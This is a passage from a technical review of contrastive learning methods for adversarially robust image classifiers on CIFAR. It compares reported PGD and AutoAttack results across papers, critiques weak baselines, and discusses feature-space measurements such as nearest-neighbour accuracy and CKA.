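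Bui and colleagues tested ResNet-20 against AutoAttack on only 1,000 images, so those results are imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Under PGD with 250 steps on all 10,000 images, adding the contrastive term to the penalty raised accuracy from 53.0% to 53.7%.

The contrastive term raised clean accuracy more consistently, by 1.3 points on ResNet-20, 2.3 on ResNet-18 and 2.8 on the WideResNet. For the two larger networks, Bui and colleagues dropped the cross-entropy on clean images, so the contrastive term was the only part of the loss that used them. Some of the gain on those networks may therefore have come from training on clean images at all, rather than from the contrastive term specifically.

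PGD alone is a poor guide to robustness, even among adversarially trained networks. On WideResNet-34-10, the contrastive term lowered accuracy under PGD by 1.0 point but raised it under AutoAttack by 1.7 points, a modest improvement that an evaluation using only PGD would have missed.

Bui and colleagues mainly propose rules for choosing which images to compare. They argue that a shark is already far from a dog in feature space, so pushing the two further apart only makes training less stable. Their rules use the network's current predictions to find the images it confuses. The table shows the rules and their results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

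| Rule | Positives | Negatives | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | All images of the anchor's class | All images of other classes | 52.7% | 40.9% |
| Hard | All images of the anchor's class | Those that the network assigns to the anchor's true class | 53.1% | 41.3% |
| Soft | All images of the anchor's class | Those that get the same prediction as the anchor | 53.4% | 40.4% |
| Leaked | Those that get the same prediction as the anchor | Those that get the same prediction as the anchor | 53.7% | 42.0% |

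With the Global rule, an anchor in a batch of 128 images and their 128 attacked copies has about 26 positives and 229 negatives. By the end of training, the Leaked rule keeps about 11 positives and 14 negatives. Accuracy goes up by one point under either attack, so most of the negatives in a standard SupCon batch seem unnecessary here. The Leaked rule saves little computation, because PGD must still attack every image and the network must classify every image.

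The Leaked rule has an odd effect when the anchor is misclassified. If the network classifies a cat as "dog", the cat's negatives include all the correctly classified dogs, which is sensible. But its positives are other cats that the network also classifies as "dog", and correctly classified cats are left out. The image's own attacked copy is the only positive that is always included. Bui and colleagues' results suggest that this does no harm overall, though they do not test it separately.

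They also tested where to apply the contrastive loss. A projection head with a single linear layer raised AutoAttack accuracy under the Global rule from 40.9% to 41.3%, while a head with two layers and a nonlinear step between them lowered it to 39.7%. They argue that this happens because a nonlinear head can bring images together in its own output while their encoder features stay apart. The differences are small and were measured on 1,000 images, but the pattern was the same under the Leaked rule.

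On CIFAR-100, the full method with the Leaked rule reached 31.9% under AutoAttack, against 25.7% for both plain adversarial training and TRADES. The perturbation budget was only 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255, and the network was again the weak ResNet-20. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet trained with the contrastive method reached 52.80%, slightly below TRADES at 53.08% and the best published defence in the comparison at 53.51%. Its clean accuracy was 87.70%, about three points higher than for either of those defences.

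### Attacking the contrastive loss during training

Bui and colleagues attack the classifier and use the resulting images in the contrastive loss. Another option is to attack the contrastive loss itself, which doesn't require the classifier's final layer and so suits a separate pre-training stage for the encoder.

*Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023) combines an attack that pushes an image's embedding away from that of another view of the same image, without using labels, with one that uses the label to raise the cross-entropy loss. The paper combines them because networks pre-trained on different tasks tend to have different weaknesses, so examples from one attack may miss weaknesses that the other can find.

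The 2023 method also pairs a randomly altered view of an image with an attacked copy of the original. Earlier methods often attacked an image after randomly cropping or recolouring it, but at test time an attacker starts from an ordinary photograph. An encoder that has learned to ignore attacks on altered images may still respond to attacks on the originals.

Adversarial Feature Alignment (AFA), the method of Park and colleagues, goes furthest in building the attack around SupCon. Its theory asks for tight, well-separated classes in feature space, and its training tries to keep them so under attack:

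$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \lambda_1 L_{SupCon} + \lambda_2 \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{AFA} \right]$$

The first term is SupCon on clean images. In the second, the anchor is an attacked image with embedding $u'_i$, and everything it is compared with is clean:

$$L_{AFA} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(u'_i \cdot u_p / \tau)}{\sum_a \exp(u'_i \cdot u_a / \tau)}$$

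For each image, the training program makes three views, one unaltered and two randomly transformed. It runs ten steps of PGD on the unaltered view and one transformed view. PGD raises $L_{AFA}$ by moving the anchor's embedding away from clean images of its own class and towards those of other classes. The program then updates the encoder to undo that movement. Park and colleagues keep the comparison images clean because attacked images would also be displaced and could pull the anchor in the wrong direction.

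Park and colleagues compared AFA with two simpler designs, measuring accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. AFA reached 57.77%, while applying SupCon only to attacked images reached 43.04%. On CIFAR-100, the gap between these two was only 1.2 points. The other design added SupCon on clean images to ordinary adversarial training and reached 41.42% on CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues attribute this design to Bui and colleagues, but it leaves attacked images out of the contrastive term, so it isn't a fair test of Bui and colleagues' method.

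The choice of views had an even larger effect. Attacking both the unaltered view and one of the transformed views gave 88.93% clean accuracy and 57.68% PGD accuracy. Attacking only the unaltered view, as the 2023 argument about test-time attacks implies one should, reduced these to 64.73% and 38.13%. AFA differs from the 2023 method in other ways, but attacking only the unaltered view was clearly not enough in this setting.

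### AFA's reported results

Park and colleagues measured AFA's robust accuracy on a classifier whose final layer was also adversarially trained. After 400 epochs of pre-training, they froze the encoder and trained this linear layer on PGD examples, for 5 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100. The table gives their main results for ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255. AdvCL and A-InfoNCE are contrastive methods that pre-train without the true labels.

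| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | PGD, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFA | 91.01% | 66.14% | 57.77% | 29.97% | 52.05% | 19.02% |
| A-InfoNCE | 83.78% | 59.16% | 54.36% | 30.47% | 41.32% | 17.23% |
| AdvCL | 80.24% | 58.40% | 53.93% | 29.86% | 41.08% | 16.83% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 80.84% | 57.04% | 51.23% | 28.25% | 40.03% | 15.58% |
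| Adversarial training | 83.77% | 57.69% | 49.18% | 25.78% | 38.15% | 14.57% |

AFA reportedly gains 13.9 points over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and loses less clean accuracy than any competing method. The reported gain on CIFAR-100 is 4.5 points.

Almost all of AFA's robustness comes from the attacked anchors, not from the adversarially trained linear layer. In one ablation, Park and colleagues pre-trained the encoder with plain SupCon, froze it, and trained the linear layer on PGD examples as in AFA. The classifier scored 31.51% on clean images and 0% under PGD, so training the linear layer this way was not enough to make SupCon features resist attack. Training on $L_{AFA}$ alone, without clean SupCon, gave 90.94% on clean images and 54.07% under PGD. Adding clean SupCon to $L_{AFA}$ gains a few more points.

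The table's comparison of AFA with AdvCL and A-InfoNCE is somewhat uneven. Park and colleagues retrained every layer of the AdvCL and A-InfoNCE networks with TRADES after pre-training, because that had worked best for them. When they retrained every layer of an AFA network adversarially, it performed about as well as existing methods, so AFA's lead depends on freezing the encoder. They suggest that full retraining damages the encoder.

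Park and colleagues report one result per method and no spread over repeated training runs, but their ablations give some indication of how large that spread might be. In the ablations, the same views that AFA uses in the main table produced 88.93% clean accuracy and 57.68% accuracy under PGD. The main table's robust accuracy matches, but its clean accuracy is 91.01%. With the lower figure, the drop in clean accuracy relative to cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 would be 3.9 points instead of the reported 1.9.

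Park and colleagues also report that AFA's accuracy rose slightly when they gave PGD more steps. Extra steps should not weaken a working attack, so this suggests that PGD gets stuck on the AFA network. AutoAttack found adversarial examples for another 5.7% of the test images. AutoAttack's figures are more reliable, but several of AFA's best results lack them. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, for example, AFA reached 41.28% under PGD, almost ten points more than A-InfoNCE, but Park and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on that network.

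In another test, the attack targeted the AFA loss instead of the predicted label. It fooled the classifier on 28.99% of images, compared with 42.23% for ordinary PGD. This lower success rate is not evidence that the classifier is safe, because the attack ignores the linear layer's boundaries, as does the encoder attack of Ghofrani and colleagues.

### How a weak baseline inflates the gain

The adversarial training baseline of Park and colleagues is 11 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD. Bui and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same dataset with the same kind of loss, and their network was only 4 points less accurate under AutoAttack. They ran PGD for 250 steps, while Park and colleagues ran it for 20.

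| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Park and colleagues | 83.77% | 49.18% | 38.15% | 11.0 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation, Park and colleagues | 80.40% | 54.71% | 49.57% | 5.1 |
| AFA, Park and colleagues | 91.01% | 57.77% | 52.05% | 5.7 |
| Adversarial training, Bui and colleagues | 82.75% | 52.95% | 48.81% | 4.1 |
| Adversarial training with contrastive term, Bui and colleagues | 85.02% | 53.40% | 50.31% | 3.1 |

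A large drop in accuracy does not prove that Park and colleagues ran AutoAttack wrongly. The accuracy of Bui and colleagues' ResNet-20 fell by 12 points, from 48.1% under ordinary PGD to 36.1% under AutoAttack, and a version of PGD that targets each wrong class in turn gave nearly the same accuracy, 36.4%, on the full test set. Adversarially trained networks can therefore have many adversarial examples that ordinary PGD misses. Bui and colleagues trained the ResNet-20 with a different optimiser and learning schedule from their ResNet-18, so either the architecture or the training could be responsible for the large drop.

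Both papers use the same ResNet-18 architecture, which suggests that the difference comes from training. Park and colleagues trained their baseline for 76 epochs, while Bui and colleagues used 200 epochs and a recipe from an earlier study on tuning adversarial training. AFA's encoder was trained for 400 epochs, each with three views per image.

Under AutoAttack, AFA scores 13.9 points higher than Park and colleagues' own adversarially trained network, but only 3.2 points higher than Bui and colleagues' network. Changing the baseline therefore removes about three quarters of the reported gain. In Park and colleagues' results, AFA has a similarly small lead of 2.5 points over adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training.

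AFA's clean accuracy is harder to dismiss, at eight points above that of Bui and colleagues' baseline, or about six if the lower of the two AFA figures is right. Higher clean accuracy also helps to explain AFA's robust accuracy, since an image counts as robust only if the network classifies the unaltered version correctly. Of the images that each network classifies correctly when unaltered, 57% are still classified correctly under AutoAttack for AFA, and 59% for Bui and colleagues' plain adversarial training. By this measure, AFA classifies more images correctly but does not make those images harder to attack.

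Park and colleagues ran a better-matched test themselves. They started from a method by Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023), which trains with TRADES on batches of 30% real photographs and 70% images generated by a diffusion model. Using one million generated images, Park and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with and without the AFA loss, which they multiplied by 0.1.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
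|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 400 epochs | 90.91% | 64.18% | 63.07% |
| TRADES, 800 epochs, larger batches | 91.18% | 65.12% | 62.39% |
| TRADES with AFA, 400 epochs | 91.79% | 64.31% | 62.94% |

With the same number of epochs and the same batch size, AFA lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.13 points, or 13 images, and raised clean accuracy by 0.88 points. The two TRADES runs differ by 0.68 points under AutoAttack, so a difference of 0.13 is well within the expected variation. The result supports a small gain in clean accuracy and no gain in robustness, although Park and colleagues describe the combination as state of the art in both.

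The experiment suggests that a contrastive term helps less when the baseline is strong. Bui and colleagues' results show the same pattern, with the full method gaining 5.9 points on their weakest network and 0.9 and 1.4 on the other two. The experiment does not rule out a benefit from AFA in its original form, because the joint version gives AFA's loss a small weight and does not freeze the encoder.

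### An angular margin in the final layer

A margin can also go into the classification loss itself, without any comparison between images. Pang and colleagues did this in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020). They scale the feature vector and each class's weight vector to length 1, so that each logit depends only on the angle $\theta_k$ between them. They then subtract a margin m from the correct class during training:

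$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_k}}$$

The constant s sets the scale of the logits. Suppose an attacked image has a cosine of 0.6 with the correct class and 0.5 with the nearest wrong one. The classification is correct, but the loss subtracts a margin of 0.2 from the correct class's cosine, leaving 0.4, so training keeps widening the gap between the two cosines. Fixing the vector lengths also stops the network from lowering its loss by scaling up the logits, which ordinary cross-entropy allows.

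Pang and colleagues report that making this change to several forms of adversarial training improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with little extra computation. The margin separates each image from the wrong classes' weight vectors, so the method needs no positives, negatives or large batches. Like the triplet term, it supplements adversarial training and relies on the training attack to find the images that the margin should protect.

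### The best defences on RobustBench

The leading RobustBench entries reach 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100, far above any contrastive method described here. With a ResNet-18, AFA reached 52.05% on CIFAR-10 and 19.02% on CIFAR-100. With a larger network and generated images, it reached 62.94% on CIFAR-10. Much of the gap comes from scale. Zekai Wang and colleagues, whose method led the leaderboard in 2023, went from a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million parameters to a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million. Park and colleagues did not have the computing power to test AFA at that size.

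Both current leaders use MeanSparse (Amini et al., 2024), which takes a large network already adversarially trained on generated images and removes small variations of its features around their average. Neither MeanSparse nor the TRADES training of Zekai Wang and colleagues includes a contrastive term.

Park and colleagues' experiments show the effect of data and model size. With AFA, AutoAttack accuracy was 10.9 points higher on their WideResNet-28-10 than on their ResNet-18, but TRADES without AFA did just as well on the larger network.

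## Experiments with robust contrastive pretraining

AFA trains its encoder with the true class labels. Other researchers pretrain an encoder on attacked images without labels and use labels only afterwards, to fit the classifier. They mainly want to get robustness from unlabelled images, but their experiments also help to show what a contrastive loss contributes on its own and what labels add.

### Pretraining on attacked views

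Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, introduced a method called ACL. It takes SimCLR's label-free contrastive loss on an image's two random views, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and adds the same loss on attacked copies of them:

$$L_{ACL} = L_{con}(x_1, x_2) + \max_{\delta_1, \delta_2} L_{con}(x_1 + \delta_1, x_2 + \delta_2)$$

The attack is five steps of PGD on the contrastive loss, so it needs no labels. It moves the embeddings of an image's two views away from each other and towards those of other images in the batch.

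The encoder has two sets of batch-normalisation settings, one for clean images and one for attacked ones, because their features differ in average and spread. Using a single set for both lowered robust accuracy after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 from 52.82% to 40.10%, below the 49.36% that Jiang and colleagues got without pretraining.

### Three ways to fit the classifier

Pretraining produces an encoder but no classifier. Researchers then use one of three procedures:

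- standard linear fitting, which freezes the encoder and trains a linear layer on clean images;
- adversarial linear fitting, which freezes the encoder and trains the linear layer on attacked images;
- full adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the encoder and the linear layer together on attacked images.

Standard linear fitting places the class boundaries using only clean features, so an attack may easily push features across a boundary. Adversarial linear fitting can move the boundaries, but an attacker can still shift the features as far as before. With ACL's frozen encoder, adversarial fitting raised accuracy under PGD from 30.31% to 44.22% and lowered clean accuracy from 79.76% to 74.22%. Full fine-tuning can also change how the encoder responds to attacks, so it can make a network robust even if the pretrained encoder was not.

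Frozen encoders have a further weakness. During pretraining, they learn to resist changes that make one image resemble another, but an attack on the finished classifier uses changes that push an image across a class boundary. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) measured the difference on CIFAR-10 in *On the Role of Contrastive Representation Learning in Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of their paper on standard training. With a standard linear layer on an encoder adversarially pretrained without labels, accuracy at 8/255 was 65.88% when PGD targeted the contrastive loss and 11.91% when it targeted the label.

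In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack on ResNet-18 networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table compares standard linear fitting with full fine-tuning. The supervised network is adversarially trained with labels. RoCL and Fan and colleagues' own method, AdvCL, are both contrastive, while AP-DPE uses other self-supervised tasks.

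| Pretraining | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-10, full | CIFAR-100, linear | CIFAR-100, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42.22% | 46.19% | 19.53% | 21.61% |
| AP-DPE | 16.07% | 48.13% | 4.17% | 22.53% |
| RoCL | 28.38% | 47.88% | 8.66% | 22.38% |
| ACL | 39.13% | 49.27% | 16.33% | 23.63% |
| AdvCL | 42.57% | 49.77% | 19.78% | 24.72% |

On CIFAR-10, the best and worst methods are 26.5 points apart with a standard linear layer but only 3.6 after full fine-tuning. AP-DPE gains 32 points and overtakes the supervised network. A good result after full fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the pretrained encoder was robust.

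Fan and colleagues report only PGD results for adversarial linear fitting, which raised accuracy by 1.6 points for AdvCL, 2.5 for ACL and 3.6 for RoCL. Jiang and colleagues found a much larger gain for ACL, 13.9 points, because their standard linear layer reached only 30.31% under PGD, compared with 42.87% in Fan and colleagues' experiments. The details of fitting a single layer can evidently matter as much as the choice of pretraining method.

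### AdvCL and its successors

AdvCL attacks the unaltered image instead of its random views, as an attacker would at test time. It compares the attacked image with two random views and a high-frequency copy, which keeps edges and fine texture but removes gradual changes in brightness and colour. Fan and colleagues chose this copy because networks rely on such detail to classify new images, and attackers tend to alter that detail.

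AdvCL also uses pseudo-labels. A separate network, pretrained on ImageNet without labels, extracts features from each training image, and k-means clusters the images by these features. Each image's cluster number serves as its label in an adversarial cross-entropy loss.

In an ablation with a standard linear layer, attacking the unaltered image gave 50.19% accuracy under PGD, while attacking the random views gave at most 43.51%. The high-frequency copy added only 0.26 points. With AFA, however, Park and colleagues found that attacking only the unaltered image greatly reduced robustness, so the best view to attack depends on the rest of the method.

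PGD also overstates AdvCL's robustness. With a standard linear layer, AdvCL leads the supervised network on CIFAR-10 by 6.1 points under PGD but by only 0.35 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the lead shrinks from 4.3 points to 0.25. Fan and colleagues checked for gradient masking by running PGD for up to 100 steps, and AdvCL stayed ahead throughout, but the extra steps did not expose the weakness that appears under AutoAttack.

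Luo, Wang and Wang (2023) found in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* that the strong random cropping and recolouring contrastive learning needs to group similar images also make the training images unlike the test images. The gap they measured between training and test images was about six times as large as with the mild augmentation used in supervised adversarial training. Strong cropping can even erase the difference between classes, since a cat photograph and a bird photograph may both contain a black region that fills the whole crop.

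Medium-strength augmentation gave 41.79% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, below the 46.23% from supervised adversarial training. Luo and colleagues therefore start with strong augmentation and gradually weaken it, while giving more weight to the attacked views. Their full method, DynACL++, then clusters the encoder's clean features and adversarially trains the whole network on the resulting pseudo-labels.

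DynACL++ reached 46.46% under AutoAttack, slightly above the supervised network. Luo and colleagues claim an 8.84-point improvement over the state of the art, but they measure it from ACL's 37.62%. The gain over the 42.57% that Fan and colleagues reported for AdvCL is 3.9 points. Luo and colleagues point out that AdvCL uses an extra network pretrained on ImageNet, but AdvCL's accuracy under PGD was only 0.35 points lower when its pseudo-labels came from a network pretrained on CIFAR-10.

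*Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty, called AIR, when an attacked image's similarities to other images depend on which random augmentation it received. On STL-10, a set of 96×96 photographs with few labels, AIR raised DynACL's robust accuracy from 46.49% to 47.66%.

### Cluster-guided attacks

In *Cluster-Guided Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Contrastive Learning*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2026) use clusters to choose the direction of the attack. They argue that attacks on the contrastive loss are often ineffective because they depend on which images are in the batch. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments*, Wahed, Tabassum and Lourentzou had already used cluster assignments to generate adversarial examples.

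Seo and colleagues' method, CGACL, first trains an encoder with ordinary SimCLR and clusters its features. In a second stage, the attack moves each image's features away from the centre of its own cluster and towards the centre of a distant one, and the encoder learns to resist this movement. The earlier method DeACL also trains in two stages but uses no clusters. Its attack only moves an image's features away from their original position.

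The table gives results for ResNet-18 with a standard linear layer. The last column is the total training time on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card.

| Method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCL | 80.85% | 50.45% | 42.57% | 19.78% | 85.8 |
| DeACL | 80.17% | 53.95% | 45.31% | 20.34% | 9.3 |
| DynACL++ | 79.79% | 49.37% | 47.05% | 19.71% | 53.7 |
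| DynACL++ with AIR | 81.86% | 49.01% | 47.12% | 20.69% | 72.6 |
| CGACL | 83.19% | 54.09% | 50.09% | 23.12% | 12.9 |

CGACL is the most robust under AutoAttack and takes less than a quarter of the time of any other method except DeACL, so extra computation does not explain its lead. AIR adds almost nothing to DynACL++ on CIFAR-10 and about a point on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, CGACL beats DeACL by 4.8 points under AutoAttack but only 0.14 under PGD, so testing with PGD alone would have missed most of the advantage. The advantage also depends on the network. Seo and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other architectures and found AutoAttack gains of 1.0 to 2.6 points. The ResNet-18 figures for DeACL come from its original paper, which may account for part of the 4.8-point gap.

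Seo and colleagues' explanation for the gain is less well supported than the gain itself. If attacks work better when they target a distant cluster, the minimum distance to the target should matter, but varying it sixfold only changed AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 49.16% and 50.59%. They reply that even neighbouring clusters usually contain different kinds of image.

### Images of the same class as negatives

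Class collision is another name for the false negatives that Gupta and colleagues linked to lower robustness in networks without adversarial training. In adversarial pretraining, class collision also weakens the attack. Suppose an attacked cat image has similarity 0.7 to another cat and 0.2 to a dog. At a temperature of 0.5, the other cat has e^((0.7 − 0.2)/0.5), or about 2.7, times as much influence on the gradient as the dog. The attack therefore moves the image mainly towards the other cat, which would not change its class, and training effort goes into making the encoder resist a harmless change.

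True labels remove the problem because SupCon treats the other cat as a positive, but pseudo-labels help only to the extent that the clusters match the classes. Seo and colleagues measured cluster purity, the average share of each cluster that belongs to its most common class. For SimCLR features, purity was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.43 on CIFAR-100, where on average more than half of a cluster belonged to other classes.

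AdvCL uses its pseudo-labels in a separate classification task that favours grouping similar images, and leaves the negatives in its contrastive loss unchanged. Adding the pseudo-labels raised accuracy under PGD from 48.89% to 50.12% with ten clusters and 50.09% with two. Two clusters cannot separate ten classes, so the gain may come less from better class information than from the cross-entropy attack, which resembles the attack the final classifier will face. The last stage of DynACL++ avoids class collision because it has no contrastive loss and amounts to ordinary adversarial training on pseudo-labels.

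### What true labels add

Ghofrani and colleagues adversarially pretrained two ResNet-50 encoders, one with SupCon and one with a label-free contrastive loss, and adversarially trained a third network with cross-entropy. The table gives CIFAR results under a 40-step PGD attack on the label with a perturbation limit of 8/255, using a standard linear layer on each contrastive encoder.

| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | PGD, CIFAR-100 |
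|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.33% | 32.52% | 47.40% | 14.80% |
| SupCon | 80.22% | 31.45% | 51.80% | 17.11% |
| Label-free | 70.13% | 11.91% | 47.58% | 7.83% |

Using labels raises the contrastive encoder's robust accuracy by 19.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.3 on CIFAR-100. Compared with cross-entropy, which also uses labels, SupCon's robust accuracy is one point lower on CIFAR-10 and about two points higher on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy is higher on both datasets.

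Full adversarial fine-tuning changed the networks' ranking. In Ghofrani and colleagues' plots, it barely changed the SupCon network's performance but greatly improved that of the label-free network, which then did better than nearly all the others. The pattern was the same under AutoAttack, which they ran only on CIFAR-100. They link the improvement to greater differences between the network's layers.

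A simpler explanation is that the label-free encoder first trains on labels during full fine-tuning, while the SupCon encoder has already used them. This explains why the label-free network catches up, but not why it ends up ahead. Label-free pretraining may teach the encoder something that training with labels does not, though class collision should put it at a disadvantage.

Contrastive pretraining makes a much larger difference when very few images are labelled than when all of them are. Jiang and colleagues used ACL pretraining and a small labelled set to produce pseudo-labels for all the training images, then trained adversarially on them. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD was 51.09% with 10% of the labels and 50.67% with 1%. Without ACL pretraining, accuracy fell from 50.43% to 30.46%. With 1% of the labels, the pseudo-labels were 86.73% accurate with ACL pretraining and 37.67%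 accurate without it.

### Separating pretraining from fine-tuning

A gain after full fine-tuning may come from the pretraining, from the additional computation or from the fine-tuning procedure. Jiang and colleagues controlled for the procedure by using the same TRADES fine-tuning on ResNet-18 networks with different starting weights:

| Starting weights | Clean, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
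| Random | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| SimCLR, no attacks | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| ACL, attacked views only | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| ACL, clean and attacked views | 82.19% | 52.82% |

Contrastive pretraining without attacks added 0.6 points of robust accuracy, and including attacks in the pretraining added another 2.9. ACL's total gain over random weights fell from 3.5 points to 1.3 on the larger WideResNet-34-10. All these figures are for accuracy under PGD attacks.

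This experiment does not control for computation. ACL pretraining lasted 1,000 epochs, with an attack at every step. The pretrained network reached 47.38% after one epoch of fine-tuning, and the randomly initialised one took 74 more epochs to match it, so pretraining shortened the second stage but added a much longer first one. More adversarial training might not have helped the randomly initialised network, since robust accuracy can fall when training continues too long. Jiang and colleagues saw it drop by one point when they prolonged ACL's fine-tuning.

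Ghofrani and colleagues come closer to controlling for computation. They reset the final layer of their adversarially trained cross-entropy network and adversarially trained the whole network again, but this did not improve it. The SupCon network also went through both stages of training and gained little. A second round of adversarial training therefore does not by itself explain the label-free network's improvement.

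Another experiment by Ghofrani and colleagues suggests that pretraining may not need adversarial examples. They pretrained encoders on clean images only, then adversarially fine-tuned every layer. PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39.32% after SupCon and 38.48% after label-free pretraining, compared with 32.52% for adversarial training with cross-entropy alone. Jiang and colleagues found almost no such benefit from clean pretraining, but their network without pretraining already scored 49.36%. Much of the gain in Ghofrani and colleagues' experiment may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

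The fine-tuning procedure can also greatly affect robust accuracy. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) tests an existing technique that fits the linear layer adversarially before fine-tuning the whole network. On photographs of dog breeds, this raised robust accuracy over ordinary full fine-tuning by an average of 23.64 points at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 11.70 points at 8/255. Researchers can therefore compare two pretraining methods fairly only if they fine-tune both networks in the same way.

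Fan and colleagues' AutoAttack results meet that condition. After full fine-tuning, AdvCL leads supervised pretraining by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10. But Bui and colleagues reached 48.81% with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that used no contrastive loss or pretraining, only about one point below AdvCL's 49.77%. Park and colleagues measured just 41.08% for AdvCL after full fine-tuning, although their PGD result was about a point higher than Fan and colleagues'. If Fan and colleagues' AutoAttack figure is right, AFA's lead over AdvCL on CIFAR-10 is 2.3 points instead of 11.

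## Measurements of features inside trained networks

Robust accuracy measures how often an attack succeeds, but not what it does inside the network. Several research groups have studied this by comparing the features of clean and attacked images. Their measurements also test the usual argument for contrastive losses. Wang and colleagues, for example, hypothesise that aligning features by class makes them "inherently resistant" to adversarial perturbations.

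### Distances, neighbours, similarity and plots

The simplest measurement is a ratio like the one Gupta and colleagues used, which compares average distances within and between classes. Scaling up all the features equally does not change it. But the averages can hide the few images that lie close to a boundary, and they leave out direction, which matters because a shift in the features changes the label only if it crosses the boundary, however long the shift is.

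Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the accuracy a network reaches when a nearest-neighbour rule on its features replaces the final layer. The rule gives each image the class of the closest training image, or sometimes the majority class among the k closest. High accuracy means that images lie among others of their class, even if the class has an irregular shape that an average distance describes badly. But the rule uses only the order of the distances, so its accuracy does not measure how wide the gap to the next class is.

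Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares two sets of features for the same images, even when they come from layers of different widths. It measures how well the similarities between pairs of images in one set match those in the other. Let X and Y hold the two sets of features, with one row per image and every column shifted to average zero. The usual linear form is

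$$CKA(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two patterns of similarity match up to scale, and 0 when they have nothing in common.

A high CKA between clean and attacked features does not guarantee robustness. Suppose a network maps all cats to one point and all dogs to the opposite point, and an attack moves each image's features to the other class's point. The features of any two images are as similar as before, so CKA is 1, but the classifier gets every attacked image wrong.

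Many papers also include a t-SNE plot, which places images with similar features close together on a plane. The method adjusts its scale to how crowded each region is, so a tight class and a loose one can look equally large. The gap between two clusters is also a poor guide to the real distance, because t-SNE is designed to preserve each image's neighbours. The layout varies with the settings and the random starting point. A plot of clean images does not show how far an attack could move them.

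### Attacked images among the wrong class

Mao and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images of deer and plotted their features from the second-to-last layer. In an undefended network, the attack moved these features into the wrong classes, where they formed separate groups according to the wrong label each image had received.

Park and colleagues confirm this shift with nearest-neighbour measurements, which don't rely on a plot. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with images attacked using 20-step PGD at 8/255.

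| Training | Nearest neighbour, clean | Network, clean | Nearest neighbour, attacked | Network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.65% | 92.87% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 81.80% | 83.77% | 47.82% | 49.18% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 86.93% | 86.49% | 43.55% | 46.29% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 81.15% | 80.84% | 49.26% | 51.23% |

In the cross-entropy network, no attacked image had a nearest neighbour from its true class, and 99.99% had one from the class the network predicted. This suggests that the attack pushed features well past the class boundary, since some features just across it would probably still have been closest to an image of their true class.

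On CIFAR-100, the cross-entropy network's prediction matched the class of the nearest neighbour for 74.83% of clean images and 96.27% of attacked ones. This suggests that the attack moves many images farther into a class than clean images of that class usually lie. The final layer and the nearest neighbour are more likely to give different classes for clean images in ambiguous regions.

After adversarial training, the network and a nearest-neighbour rule agree less often than their similar accuracies in the table suggest. On CIFAR-10, the network's label matched that of the single nearest neighbour for 76.56% of clean images and 67.95% of attacked ones. A majority vote among 100 neighbours raised agreement to 87.74% and 83.04%. With AFA, Park and colleagues' contrastive method, agreement with a single neighbour was higher, at 95.34% and 84.43%.

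Park and colleagues repeated the nearest-neighbour test at each layer. At the first layer, accuracy was about the same for clean and attacked images. The two accuracies diverged in deeper layers, and at the last layer before the logits they were close to the network's own accuracies. The attack's effect on the features therefore builds up over many layers.

### How far the features move

Mao and colleagues measured the shift with two ratios. The first divides the average distance between attacked images and clean images of their true class by the average distance among those clean images. The second is the same ratio for the wrong class, computed only over attacked images that the network mislabels. The table shows both for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, next to accuracy under PGD with 20 restarts.

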